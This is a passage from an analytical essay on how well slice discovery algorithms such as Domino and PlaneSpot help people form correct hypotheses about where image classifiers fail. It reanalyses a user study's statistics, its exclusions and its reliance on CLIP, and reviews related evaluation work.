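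Plumb and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Earlier researchers had reported that an ImageNet classifier recognised tench, a freshwater fish, by the hands holding it. Plumb and colleagues suspected that the classifier's real problem was with fish underwater, so they collected 40 Google Images photos each of tench being held, in nets and underwater. The classifier recognised all 40 held fish, 39 in nets and 35 underwater. They took this as confirmation. The result does favour their hypothesis, but if held and underwater fish were equally easy to recognise, all five misses would still fall in one of those two groups about one time in 18. The difference is also far below 20 points.

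These calculations assume that photos are drawn at random, but the top photos in a CLIP ranking are not. Labelling more photos from the same ranking reduces random error but may do little to reduce the bias from retrieval.

### Labelling everything, planting failures, generating photos

The most direct way to avoid retrieval bias is to check every photo. Zhang and colleagues did roughly this to build a benchmark. Three senior researchers wrote 42 hypotheses about the errors of object detectors and a segmentation model (which outlines objects), and a team of annotators matched them to the relevant objects in about 12,000 images. The work took 1,500 person-hours, or about 36 hours per hypothesis. Matching alone would have taken less time, because the annotators also corrected the objects' outlines. At the same rate, 180 hypotheses would take around 6,400 hours, more than three years of full-time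 work for one person. Johnson and colleagues' sampling procedure requires looking at no more than 80 photos per hypothesis.

For their own tool, Zhang and colleagues use a *vision-language model*, which takes a picture and a question and answers in text, to judge whether the hypothesis fits an object. They convert the relative weight it gives to "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1. They accept the hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises, instead of requiring a fixed gap in error rates. On their benchmark, this separated real failures from false ones slightly better than a threshold on error rates, improving the F1 score by 3.7% on average.

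This makes it practical to score every candidate, but a high score may mean only that the match is easy to recognise. If the vision-language model is most confident about clear, central views, the highest scores will go to the photos that are easiest for the tested model. Its error rate could then fall as the score rises, even if the hypothesised failure is real.

Researchers can avoid the search by planting the failures. Plumb and colleagues generated simple pictures of shapes and trained models to detect whether a picture contained a square. They chose groups, such as pictures with both a square and a circle, and gave every training picture in those groups the wrong label. The trained models were right on 99% of pictures outside the planted groups and on almost none inside them. Because the researchers knew in advance which groups the models would fail on, they could grade a hypothesis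 without retrieving any pictures.

Somebody would still have to decide whether a user's sentence describes the planted group. Each group had five to seven defining features, such as a speckled background, a striped square of a certain colour and some text. A participant who writes "striped squares" is partly right, and it isn't obvious how to score the answer.

A bigger concern is whether planted failures resemble natural ones. Plumb and colleagues tried gentler ways of creating them in 50 test set-ups. Mislabelling half of the group's training pictures produced failures in 36 set-ups, and mislabelling 30% produced them in five. Leaving the group out of training, which is closer to how a real model comes to fail on something rare, didn't produce them in any. The reliable method is to teach the model the wrong answer, and Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether the resulting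 failures differ from natural ones.

Even planting failures isn't reliable with photographs. The models learned all of the planted failures in only 65 of 90 set-ups, and failures were harder to plant in groups defined by two objects, such as elephants with people, than in groups defined by one. A participant would also get no credit for describing one of the model's natural failures, and neither would an algorithm.

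Wiles and colleagues avoid a shortage of test pictures by generating them. They give a description to an image generator, run the classifier on the results, and compare its error rate with the rate on pictures generated from the class name alone. They could measure a failure rate of half a percent because they can make as many pictures as they like.

But the generator may change more than the description specifies. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested an ImageNet classifier on pictures of plates in the grass made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Accuracy was 2% because the generated plates were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. A user who missed this could wrongly blame the grass. They then adapted the generator to each class using ImageNet's photos. On the new pictures, accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates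 in the grass and 6% for empty plates.

The comparison Wiles and colleagues make would probably have prevented the mistake. Stable Diffusion also leaves the plate empty when the prompt is "a photo of a plate", so accuracy on the reference pictures would have been very low too, and almost the same as accuracy on the grass pictures. But the comparison would also have hidden the 15-point drop that grass does cause. A matched reference protects against false alarms here, much as it does with retrieved photos, but it can't reveal an effect hidden by a larger one.

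Newer generators make more convincing pictures, but these are still not interchangeable with photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on pictures from a recent model, Qwen, was right on 97.9% of new pictures from the same source but only 9.9% of real photos. For the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 79.6% and 45.5%. These results are about training on generated pictures rather than testing with them, but they suggest that generated classes are easier to tell apart than real ones, so a model could pass a test made of generated pictures and still fail on real photos.

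Taking new photographs avoids most of these problems. Vendrow and colleagues note that it gives the researcher strong control over what is in the picture, but it is slow and expensive, and hardly feasible for subjects such as polar bears.

### Descriptions too vague to test

All of these methods assume that the words in a hypothesis describe a definite group. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a practitioner who believes that a detector misses stop signs "far away from the camera". If accuracy falls steadily with distance, the gap might be 10 points when "far" means beyond 20 metres and 30 points when it means beyond 60. Whether the hypothesis is correct then depends on who does the labelling, even if that person makes no mistakes.

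The labelling guide helps somewhat, because the labeller can use the photos the participant marked to decide where to place the boundary. But the labeller is then completing the hypothesis for the participant, so two participants who both wrote "far away" but marked different photos could get different verdicts.

An appealing alternative is to treat the description as a matter of degree, which the scores in Zhang and colleagues make possible. When they tested "very distant cars", errors showed no consistent trend as the score rose, and the method rejected the hypothesis. Distance may not have increased the detectors' errors, or the vision-language model may have judged distance poorly.

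Some failures have no clear boundary. Plumb and colleagues looked at a model that was less confident about baseball gloves when the people with them weren't on a baseball field. Its confidence fell gradually as photos became more like that group, and it was already lower on similar photos that did show a field. A precise definition of such a failure has to set a cutoff somewhere in the decline. For the stop signs, a practitioner could define "far away" as less than 30 pixels tall, which anyone can check, but a small sign close to the camera would then count as far away.

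## A controlled comparison of two slicing algorithms with randomly chosen errors

Johnson and colleagues checked hypotheses this way in a controlled experiment, which they believed was the first to test whether slice discovery algorithms lead people to correct beliefs about a model. Participants looked at slices from Domino, slices from PlaneSpot, or randomly chosen errors, and wrote down where they thought the model underperformed. Of the hypotheses the researchers could test, 73% were correct with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Domino's lead over random errors is probably real, though less certain than the published p-value of 0.0007 suggests. The study is too small to tell whether PlaneSpot helps.

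### What the participants saw

The researchers took a ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, and trained it further on 15% of the photos in COCO. They used another 10% to choose the best version and kept an unusually large 75% for testing, so that the slicing algorithms had plenty of photos to sort. They planted no failures because they wanted to know how the algorithms handle naturally occurring errors.

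They then picked five classes at random from those in which the model found at least half of the objects: airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli. Each algorithm ran on one class at a time, with its default settings, and returned its top four slices. As a baseline, the researchers drew four random batches per class from the photos in which the model had missed the object. The study had 60 slices in total, counting each batch as a slice.

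The 15 participants were full-time computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had practical experience. They took part online for 30 to 55 minutes, and each received a $20 gift card.

For each class, a participant first saw the model's accuracy and 40 random photos. They then saw the slices one at a time, each represented by its 20 most typical photos, with a red border around those the model got wrong. For each slice, the participant wrote one hypothesis, ticked the photos that fitted it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. The hypothesis had to name a single concept, even if the photos seemed unrelated. In a pilot study without this rule, people often joined two groups with "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal.

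Each participant worked on three classes, and the photos for each class came from a different source. One participant, for example, got random errors for airplanes, PlaneSpot's slices for trains and Domino's for giraffes. The order was random, and participants didn't know where a slice came from. Three people looked at each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

This is a good design for such a small group. Every participant used all three sources, so one very able student couldn't improve the results of only one algorithm. Nobody saw the same class twice, so nothing a participant learned about giraffes from Domino could help with PlaneSpot. Hiding the source probably worked less well for the random batches, in which all 20 photos had red borders and usually no common theme. A participant who noticed this might have rated those batches as harder without trying very hard to describe them.

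### Why compare with random errors?

The baseline imitates what a practitioner without a slicing tool would probably do, which is scroll through a folder of the model's mistakes. It also isolates the effect of grouping, since participants saw the same number of photos on the same kind of screen in all three conditions.

A comparison with random errors is necessary because people can find failures without a slicing algorithm. If a third of the missed giraffes are partly hidden by trees, about seven of 20 random errors will show a partly hidden giraffe, and an attentive person may well notice the pattern. Without the baseline, a reader might have given Domino full credit for the 73% of hypotheses that were correct, even though 35% were correct when people saw random errors.

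The baseline condition is harder than the real practice it imitates in one respect. Participants saw up to 80 different errors from one class in four separate batches and had to write a hypothesis for each batch, whereas a practitioner would look at all 80 together and describe only what stood out. On the other hand, a participant who spotted the same common problem in all four batches could be right four times, because the score is the number of correct hypotheses, not the number of distinct failures. A team that wants a list of different problems to fix would care more about the number of distinct failures.

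Of several possible baselines that were stronger or more informative, the most useful would have been to show people the 40 random photos of the class and ask for hypotheses straight away. People already know that small, dark or half-hidden objects are hard to see, and some of the 35% may come from that knowledge alone.

Another option was to group the photos by content and ignore the model's errors, as the standard clustering algorithm *K*-means does. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which introduces a newer slice discovery algorithm, includes *K*-means as a comparison. If people did as well with *K*-means clusters of CLIP embeddings as with Domino, the benefit would come from seeing similar photos together, and Domino's more elaborate clustering would not help them further.

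The researchers could also have sorted the errors, for example by putting the model's most confident misses first. Practitioners often work from sorted lists, so *VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) compares an interactive tool with a sorted list of images.

Simple methods sometimes outperform more complex ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested a method that divides the data by true label and predicted label. On slices caused by spurious correlations, it recovered the failing group better than Domino's clustering method. Within a single class, this division produces two groups, the objects the model found and those it missed. The baseline in the user study is a random sample of the missed objects.

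The omission of other slicing algorithms matters less, because Domino and PlaneSpot led the benchmarks when the study ran. In Plumb and colleagues' test on COCO, the older methods Spotlight and Barlow found 14% and 9% of the planted failures, far fewer than Domino or PlaneSpot.

### More correct hypotheses with Domino

The table gives the main results and the share of correct hypotheses under the two other ways of checking them, all at a threshold of τ = 0.2.

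| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses, main procedure | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Correct, compared with the whole class | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Correct, contrastive ranking and whole class | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| Average number of matching photos, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

The percentages depend heavily on the checking procedure, but Domino's lead over random errors was similar in all three analyses, at 38 points in the main one and 33 and 41 points in the other two. Domino was also significantly better than random errors at all seven values of the threshold τ that Johnson and colleagues tried, with p-values between 0.0004 and 0.015.

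PlaneSpot differed significantly from random errors at only one of seven thresholds (τ = 0.3, p = 0.042), which is weak evidence. At τ = 0.2, it did 14 points better than random errors, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 7 points worse to 34 points better. PlaneSpot could therefore be no more helpful than random errors or nearly as helpful as Domino. A study would need roughly 200 independent hypotheses per condition to detect a true 14-point difference 80% of the time, and this one had fewer than 60.

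Only Domino beat the baseline, but it is less clear that Domino is better than PlaneSpot. In the direct comparison, the difference is 24 points (p = 0.059), and it wasn't significant at any of the seven thresholds. It was significant with contrastive ranking (p = 0.032).

Participants' own impressions of the two algorithms' slices were similar. On average, they ticked about 13 of the 20 photos as matching their hypothesis with either algorithm, and about nine with random errors. The difficulty ratings followed the same pattern. The published test statistics imply that, if every rating of a Domino slice is paired with every rating of a random batch, the Domino slice was rated easier to describe in 78% of pairs, counting ties as half. The same comparison gives 74% for PlaneSpot. When the two algorithms are compared with each other, PlaneSpot was rated easier in 47% of pairs.

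Many slices were also poor, despite the averages. For 30% of the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot, fewer than half of the photos matched. Even with Domino, more than one in four tested hypotheses was wrong.

### The hypotheses that nobody could test

These percentages leave out the 44 hypotheses for which the researchers found fewer than 15 matching photos. The exclusions matter more because they were spread unevenly across the three conditions.

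The study's appendix lists 51 tested hypotheses for random errors, 44 for PlaneSpot and 43 for Domino, but the figures for the two algorithms are almost certainly misprints. The three counts add up to 138, while the main text gives 136. They also don't fit the reported percentages, because no whole number out of 44 rounds to 49%, and none out of 43 rounds to 73%. Counts of 51, 41 and 44 add up to 136, and 18, 20 and 32 correct hypotheses then give the reported 35%, 49% and 73%. With these counts, 70 of the 136 hypotheses are correct, and the F statistic matches the published 7.281 to all three decimal places.

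On the corrected counts, the exclusions removed 9 hypotheses from the baseline, 19 from PlaneSpot and 16 from Domino. (The printed counts give 9, 16 and 17, which is just as uneven.) The baseline probably lost fewer because a random batch prompts a broad description that fits many photos, while a themed slice prompts a specific one, such as giraffes drinking at a river.

Nobody knows how many of the excluded hypotheses were true, but the possibilities have limits:

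| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses written | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tested | 44 | 41 | 51 |
| Correct | 32 | 20 | 18 |
| Share correct if all untested ones were false | 53% | 33% | 30% |
| Share correct if all untested ones were true | 80% | 65% | 45% |

In the worst case for Domino, where all of its untested hypotheses were false and all of the random baseline's were true, Domino would still lead by 53% to 45%, but a difference that small could easily be chance. In the best case, it would lead by 50 points. PlaneSpot could be anywhere from 12 points behind the random baseline to 35 points ahead.

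The worst case for Domino is far-fetched. Even if all 16 of its untested hypotheses were false, an ordinary significance test would still favour Domino as long as no more than three of the baseline's nine untested hypotheses were true, and the baseline's success rate on tested hypotheses would predict three. The contrastive ranking is also somewhat reassuring, because it left fewer hypotheses untested and Domino's lead was slightly larger there than in the main analysis.

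There is also a good argument for counting an untestable hypothesis as a failure, even if it is true. A practitioner who can't find 15 matching photos in a large test set can't confirm the hypothesis and may struggle to collect data for a repair. If only confirmed hypotheses count as successes, the success rates are 53% for Domino, 33% for PlaneSpot and 30% for random errors. Domino still leads random errors by 23 points, but PlaneSpot's lead shrinks to 3. However, rare failures can be the most dangerous, and this scoring gives a tool no credit for pointing to them.

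### Many answers from few people and few slices

Johnson and colleagues calculated their standard errors as if the 136 answers were independent. For Domino, 32 correct answers out of 44 give √(0.727 × 0.273 / 44) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points, almost the same as the 6.8 they report. But the answers came from 15 people and covered 60 slices, and answers from the same person or about the same slice tend to be similar.

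The bigger worry is that several hypotheses come from the same slice. All three readers of one PlaneSpot slice wrote that the model misses broccoli on pizza. If that is true, three hypotheses count as correct, although together they provide only one fact about the model and one about PlaneSpot. An algorithm that found a few good slices by chance would therefore look better than it is.

Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with a *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

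design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. With three readers per slice and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2. Domino's 44 answers then carry as much information as 22 independent ones, and the standard error grows by about 41% (a factor of √2).

The true ρ is unknown, so the next table shows three possible values. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for Domino's 37-point lead over randomly chosen errors (38 points if one subtracts the rounded percentages).

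| ρ | Design effect | Interval for Domino's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 to 56 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 to 64 points |
| 1 | 3 | 5 to 70 points |

Domino's lead remains distinguishable from chance even if the second and third readers of a slice added no information. The table somewhat overstates the problem of readers sharing a slice, because after the exclusions most slices had fewer than three tested hypotheses. If untestable hypotheses count as failures, Domino's lead is 23 points, with an interval from 6 to 40 under independence. But adding a design effect of 2 widens that interval to −1 to 48, and the lead is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

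Dependence between answers from the same person is less of a problem here. Someone who writes good hypotheses raises the scores of all three conditions, so the effect largely cancels when the researchers subtract one condition's score from another's. The effect of an easy class largely cancels too, but the effect of an algorithm happening to suit one class does not. For each algorithm and class, the same three people read the same four slices, which makes a cluster of 12 answers. If Domino works much better on broccoli than on trains, the answers within each cluster will rise or fall together, and a correlation of only 0.1 would produce a design effect of 2.1. The study also has only five classes from which to generalise to other objects.

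A *mixed-effects model* would deal with most of this in a single analysis. It estimates the effect of each algorithm while allowing people and slices to vary at random around the average. For this study, a suitable version is

log-odds(correct) = class + algorithm + person + slice

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being correct and the probability of being wrong. The model estimates a separate value for each class and each algorithm. It treats the values for individual people and slices as coming from two bell curves centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve. If slices differ a lot, the precision of the estimates depends less on the number of answers and more on the number of slices, which is 20 per algorithm. The model can also handle the uneven numbers left by the exclusions, but it can't show whether the missing hypotheses were true. Adding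 a term for each combination of algorithm and class would account for the broccoli problem, but five classes are too few to estimate these terms well.

Such a model accounts only for the groupings that researchers include in it. In *VLSlice*, 22 people each used one of two interfaces for two tasks. The analysis found that users of the interactive tool collected about 85 more images per task (p = 0.017). It allowed results to vary by task but had no term for the participant, so it treated two results from one person as if they came from two people.

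Johnson and colleagues have published their labelling guide and the photos they matched to each description, which are much of what a reanalysis would need. A cruder check would also be enough, such as computing the share of correct hypotheses for each slice and comparing 20 Domino slices with 20 random batches.

### Domino and the test both rely on CLIP

Domino relies on CLIP to group photos, and the researchers also used CLIP to find the photos for testing each hypothesis. PlaneSpot doesn't use CLIP, so Domino may have an advantage that no statistical model can correct and that has little to do with what its users learned.

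Suppose Domino finds a region of CLIP's embedding space where the model misses many giraffes, and a participant describes the photos accurately. CLIP places the description near those photos, and the search covers the same test set the slice came from, so it will tend to return the same photos. The errors that prompted the hypothesis can then be counted as evidence for it.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model finds 80% of the objects in a class, and a hypothesis matches 13 photos in a slice, all of them misses. If all 13 are among the 40 photos used for testing, and the model gets 80% of the other 27 right, its accuracy on the 40 is 54%. That is 26 points below its accuracy on the class, so the hypothesis passes, even though the model does no worse than usual on any photo the participant hadn't seen. With nine matching photos, the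 average for random errors, the gap is 18 points and the hypothesis fails.

This is an extreme case, and two findings suggest that it isn't the main explanation. PlaneSpot's slices had just as many matching photos as Domino's, yet far fewer of its hypotheses passed. Within each algorithm, hypotheses that fitted more photos were also no more likely to be correct. There could still be a smaller benefit specific to Domino, since all three checking procedures use CLIP. Removing the photos that participants had seen, or searching with a model unrelated to CLIP, would be an easy way to find out.

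The shared CLIP embedding could also have helped Domino's users actually learn more. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text, so photos that it places together may be ones that people can describe accurately.

### No replication by late 2026

Johnson and colleagues published the study in November 2023. Three years later, nobody appears to have replicated it, at least outside specialist fields such as medical imaging. No direct follow-up seems to have tested newer slicing algorithms by checking whether users' hypotheses are true.

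Several later papers cite the study but evaluate their own tools in other ways. *VISLIX* (2025) introduces a tool that explains slices with language models. Six experts explored the tool, commented on it and rated it, and most of their comments were favourable. But some of the explanations were wrong. One attributed a dog detector's errors to mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the more likely problem was that the detector had found only part of the animal. A test of users' hypotheses would show how often such explanations mislead them.

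According to *HiBug2* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), one reason there is no standard evaluation is that tools involve people at different stages. Some have a person label the clusters that an algorithm finds, while others label every image automatically and then look for combinations of labels with high error rates. An experiment that asks people to describe 20 photos doesn't suit a tool that already supplies the description, though researchers could still check whether the user's final belief is true.

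*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) comes closest to continuing this study, and it addresses the finding that slices can mislead. Its tool, SemSlicer, starts from a hypothesis and tries to collect *all* the examples that fit it, so that the user can measure the model's performance on the whole group. This helps users check a hypothesis but leaves open which algorithm produces better hypotheses.

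Developers of new algorithms still compare them with Domino on automatic scores. *CB-SLICE* and Zhang et al. both use precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical examples that belong to a known failing group. PlaneSpot beat Domino on a benchmark of known failures but then did worse with people, so a better score than Domino's is weak evidence that users will learn more.

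## Why a coherent slice can mislead and why its readers disagree

Developers of slice discovery algorithms usually want a slice to contain many errors and to have a theme that a person can name. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) includes both in its definition of the task, and *CB-SLICE* ranks its slices partly by how close their members lie to the slice's centre. However, twenty photos from a high-error slice might all show a giraffe behind a fence even if the model has no general trouble with giraffes behind fences. Johnson and colleagues used the hypotheses from their experiment to test the assumption that a slice's theme identifies what the model has trouble with, and found no evidence for it.

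### Coherent slices were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis

They measured coherence by counting how many of 20 photos a participant ticked as fitting the participant's own description. They left out the random errors and compared this count with correctness for the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two orderings are unrelated, was 0.06 (p = 0.60). It was 0.08 when they used the size of the performance gap instead of pass or fail, and 0.08 and 0.07 with their two alternative checking procedures.

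Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot. The two algorithms also scored almost the same on this measure of coherence, so a developer who compared them on coherence alone would have had no reason to think Domino might lead to more correct hypotheses.

Johnson and colleagues had predicted that coherence would not predict correctness, and they count the result as support. A correlation that isn't significant is weak evidence for no relationship, though, so it helps to work out which correlations the data allow. The usual approximation transforms the correlation r and attaches a standard error that depends on the number of hypotheses, n:

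z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

The 95% interval for the correlation (r = 0.06, n = 87) runs from about −0.15 to 0.27, and using the corrected count of 85 hypotheses hardly changes it. If the chance of being correct rises steadily with coherence, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that the more coherent half of the hypotheses was correct about 72% of the time and the other half about 50%. That difference is large enough to matter to a practitioner. The interval also assumes that the answers are independent, and a design effect of 2 would widen it to roughly −0.25 to 0.35. The study therefore gives good reason not to treat coherence as proof of correctness, but coherence could still be a modest clue.

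The measure also has a problem, because participants can get a high count by writing a broad description. "Giraffes outdoors" might fit all 20 photos even if they have nothing else in common, and the instructions asked for a description that fitted as many photos as possible. Broad descriptions are also less likely to be correct. If a description covers 70% of the class, the model's accuracy has to be 67 points lower inside the group than outside it for the group to fall 20 points below the class as a whole. Broad descriptions could therefore hide a real benefit of coherence. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their count is only one possible measure. One that ignores the description, such as the similarity between the photos, would help to show whether coherence has a benefit that the count missed.

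The result also doesn't show that incoherent slices are useful. Random errors usually have no common theme, and they led to the smallest share of correct hypotheses. The study required a hypothesis for every slice, whereas a practitioner looking at 20 unrelated photos would probably move on to the next slice. A slice may need some coherence to suggest a hypothesis, even if coherence is a poor indicator of whether that hypothesis is correct.

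### How choosing errors can create a false pattern

Johnson and colleagues think coherent slices mislead because the algorithms search for errors. An algorithm may return mostly the model's errors from a group of photos, as in the earlier example of the zebras with people.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photos of giraffes, and the model detects the giraffe in 800 of them. In 200 of the photos the giraffe is behind a fence, and the model detects 160 of those, so fences make no difference. An algorithm then returns 20 similar photos of giraffes behind fences, and the model misses the giraffe in 16 of them.

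| | Photos | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slice that the user sees | 20 | 16 | 20% |
| All other giraffes behind fences | 180 | 24 | 87% |
| All giraffes behind fences | 200 | 40 | 80% |
| All giraffes | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |

The slice is perfectly coherent, since every photo fits the description, but the performance gap is zero. Knowing some statistics could even mislead a reader further, because the algorithm chose these photos partly because the model missed them, and a calculation that assumes a random draw ignores this. If 20 of the 200 photos were drawn at random, 16 or more would be misses only about once in a billion draws, which makes the pattern look overwhelming.

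Domino and PlaneSpot could both produce such a slice, because they use the model's errors both to cluster photos and to rank the clusters. Photos of giraffes behind fences can end up in two clusters, one of detected giraffes and one of missed giraffes, and the second will rank higher. The user then sees the misses but not the similar photos that the model got right. Johnson and colleagues describe this as intended behavior, since the developers designed the algorithms to return errors.

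In the example, participants saw 40 random photos before they saw the slices. About eight of those photos would show a fence, and the model would have detected the giraffe in about six of the eight. Participants therefore saw evidence against the fence hypothesis before any of them had thought of it.

A slice can also contain a real failure that the reader describes wrongly. Perhaps the 16 missed giraffes were photographed at dusk, and the model often misses giraffes at dusk, with or without a fence. A reader who blames the fence because it is in every photo is wrong about the cause, though the slice is still worth investigating.

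The published results don't show how often either of these things happened. The questionnaire asked participants to estimate the model's accuracy on the group they had described and to rate their confidence in that estimate, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Those answers would show whether people assume that the slice's error rate applies to the whole group.

Picking the worst of many groups can also make failures look worse than they are, even when nobody picks photos from within a group. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, looked for patterns in the errors of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 115 questions about long documents. In one analysis, they split the questions into two parts and tested 34 yes-or-no properties. In the first part, 20 of the properties came with a difference of at least 10 percentage points in error rate. Only three of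 those 20 came with a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction in the second part. The property that looked least like chance was a high density of names and similar phrases. With this property, the error rate was 36 points lower in the first part and 5 points lower in the second.

The patterns that shrank may still be real, because the samples were small. In simulations of an audit this size, the method that Repantis and colleagues propose confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 4% of the time.

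### Three readers, often three descriptions

Three participants described each of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three gave the same description for 10 slices (25%), including one they described as broccoli on pizza. Only two agreed on 18 slices (45%), and all three differed on the other 12 (30%).

These figures depend on what counts as the same description. Johnson and colleagues asked two annotators to compare all 120 pairs of hypotheses about the same slice and mark a pair as synonymous if both descriptions applied to exactly the same images. "Black-and-white photos of giraffes" and "giraffes in greyscale" are synonymous, but "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" are not, because a child can be near broccoli without eating it.

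Both annotators marked 26 pairs as synonymous, and only one annotator marked another 22. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, works out at a little under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers counted a pair as synonymous if either annotator did. Under this lenient rule, two readers of the same slice gave the same description 40% of the time. If the researchers had required both annotators to agree, that figure would have been 22%, all three readers would have agreed on at most 8 slices, and all three would have differed on at least 14.

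However, the definition of a synonym is very strict. "Giraffes behind fences" and "giraffes in zoos" count as different, although pictures collected for either description would be much the same. Some of the disagreement must therefore be about the boundaries of a group rather than what is wrong with the model.

This disagreement is a serious problem for a company in which only one analyst reads each slice, because the company's decision to pay for more photos at dusk or more photos of fences may depend on which analyst read it.

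But some of the disagreement probably comes from slices with more than one theme. Participants could name only one concept, so if a slice contained silhouetted giraffes and striped animals, one participant might name the silhouettes and another the stripes. Both answers would be accurate, and together they would describe more of the slice than either did alone.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidate hypotheses for a slice. This would help the team decide what to test, though it can't establish which hypothesis is true. If one reader blames the fence and another blames the dusk, the team can test the model on giraffes behind fences in daylight and on giraffes without fences at dusk. If accuracy falls only at dusk, the fence isn't the problem. An analyst who had thought only of fences might have tested them, found nothing, and not known what to try next.

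Testing more hypotheses also produces more false alarms. In the earlier illustration with 15 photos, a group with no true gap passed the test about 6% of the time. With three independent hypotheses of that kind, the chance that at least one passes is about 17%.

Agreement doesn't make a hypothesis true either. All three readers might notice the same fence even if the fence isn't why the model fails. The study doesn't report whether unanimous hypotheses were correct more often than the others, so it's unclear whether agreement would work as a quick check.

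### Noticing what nobody mentioned

Readers of a slice have to notice the feature that matters, and people seem to be bad at this when they don't know what to look for. The evidence comes from a study of a different kind of tool, which explains a model's individual predictions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some models to rely on a planted signal, such as a text tag in the image. They asked 200 people, about a quarter of whom had no familiarity with machine learning, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

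Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three explanations: a heatmap of influential pixels (SmoothGrad), scores for how much the model relies on particular named concepts (TCAV), or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings for models that did rely on a planted signal:

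| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which indicates more doubt but not rejection. Participants who saw influential training images also gave a median rating of 3 to models that did not rely on a planted signal, so the images did little to help them tell good models from bad. Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty models, and TCAV can test only concepts that someone has already named.

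Unlike Johnson and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues knew exactly what was wrong with each model. But they measured deployment ratings, and a participant could reject a faulty model for the wrong reason. The comparison with slices is also loose, because slice discovery can collect the failing photos before anyone suspects a cause, which is an advantage over TCAV. Even so, the reader still has to put the cause into words, and could overlook something like a blurred background as easily in 20 photos as in a heatmap.

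Explanations, like coherent slices, can feel more helpful than they are. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a simulated task of matching papers to reviewers. Most participants believed that highlights from popular explanation methods helped them, but they made significantly worse decisions with the highlights than without them.

### Showing users what the slice leaves out

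Several participants in the slice study told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted to see how the model did on more than the 20 photos, and one wanted to search for other images to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was". The researchers propose that the tools show a more representative sample of the group, show evidence against the user's hypothesis, and let users test a hypothesis while they work.

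A representative sample would expose the false pattern in the giraffe example. Twenty random photos of giraffes behind fences would include about four misses, the same rate as for giraffes in general. But nobody knows the group is "giraffes behind fences" until a user says so. A tool could partly solve this by showing the photos most similar to the slice, whether or not the model got them right.

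Another solution is to define the groups before looking at the errors. *HiBug2* does this by tagging every image first, so each group includes the images the model got right as well as those it got wrong. But it searches very many tag combinations and keeps groups with as few as 10 images. It reports about 500 error slices for CLIP. Among so many small groups, some will look bad by chance, so the findings still need checking on new data.

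*What Is Wrong with My Model?* tested SemSlicer, a tool that tries to collect every example fitting a hypothesis, on 26 groups whose true members were already known. A model did significantly worse than average on seven of these groups, and SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven, with one false alarm. The false alarm was a group of comments about gay people in a test of hate speech detection. The model was right on 70.6% of the true group, slightly above its average of 69.4%, but on only 63.8% of the comments that SemSlicer collected. SemSlicer did not select examples by whether the model got them wrong, so a group can mislead simply because it includes examples that don't belong or omits some that do.

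Evidence against a hypothesis means examples that fit the description but that the model got right. Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools retrieve examples similar to those that already support the hypothesis, which may encourage confirmation bias. VLSlice's counterfactual clusters partly address this. Showing users only evidence against a hypothesis can also mislead them. If the model detected only 40% of the 200 giraffes behind fences, a user could be shown 80 successes and might drop a correct hypothesis. Users need to know how common the successes are. The individual photos are more useful for revising a hypothesis, for instance if all the detected giraffes are in daylight.

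The third proposal, testing while the user works, is easiest when the data already have labelled features. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) built *Divisi*, a tool that finds groups defined by simple rules and lets users switch each part of a rule on or off. They tried it on prompts that lead language models to give unsafe responses. For prompts with both a word related to law enforcement and a word such as "laws", both recorded responses were unsafe 84% of the time. The figure was 80% with only the law enforcement condition and 52% with only the "laws" condition. Two analysts who disagreed about which words mattered could have settled the question in seconds by switching each condition off in turn.

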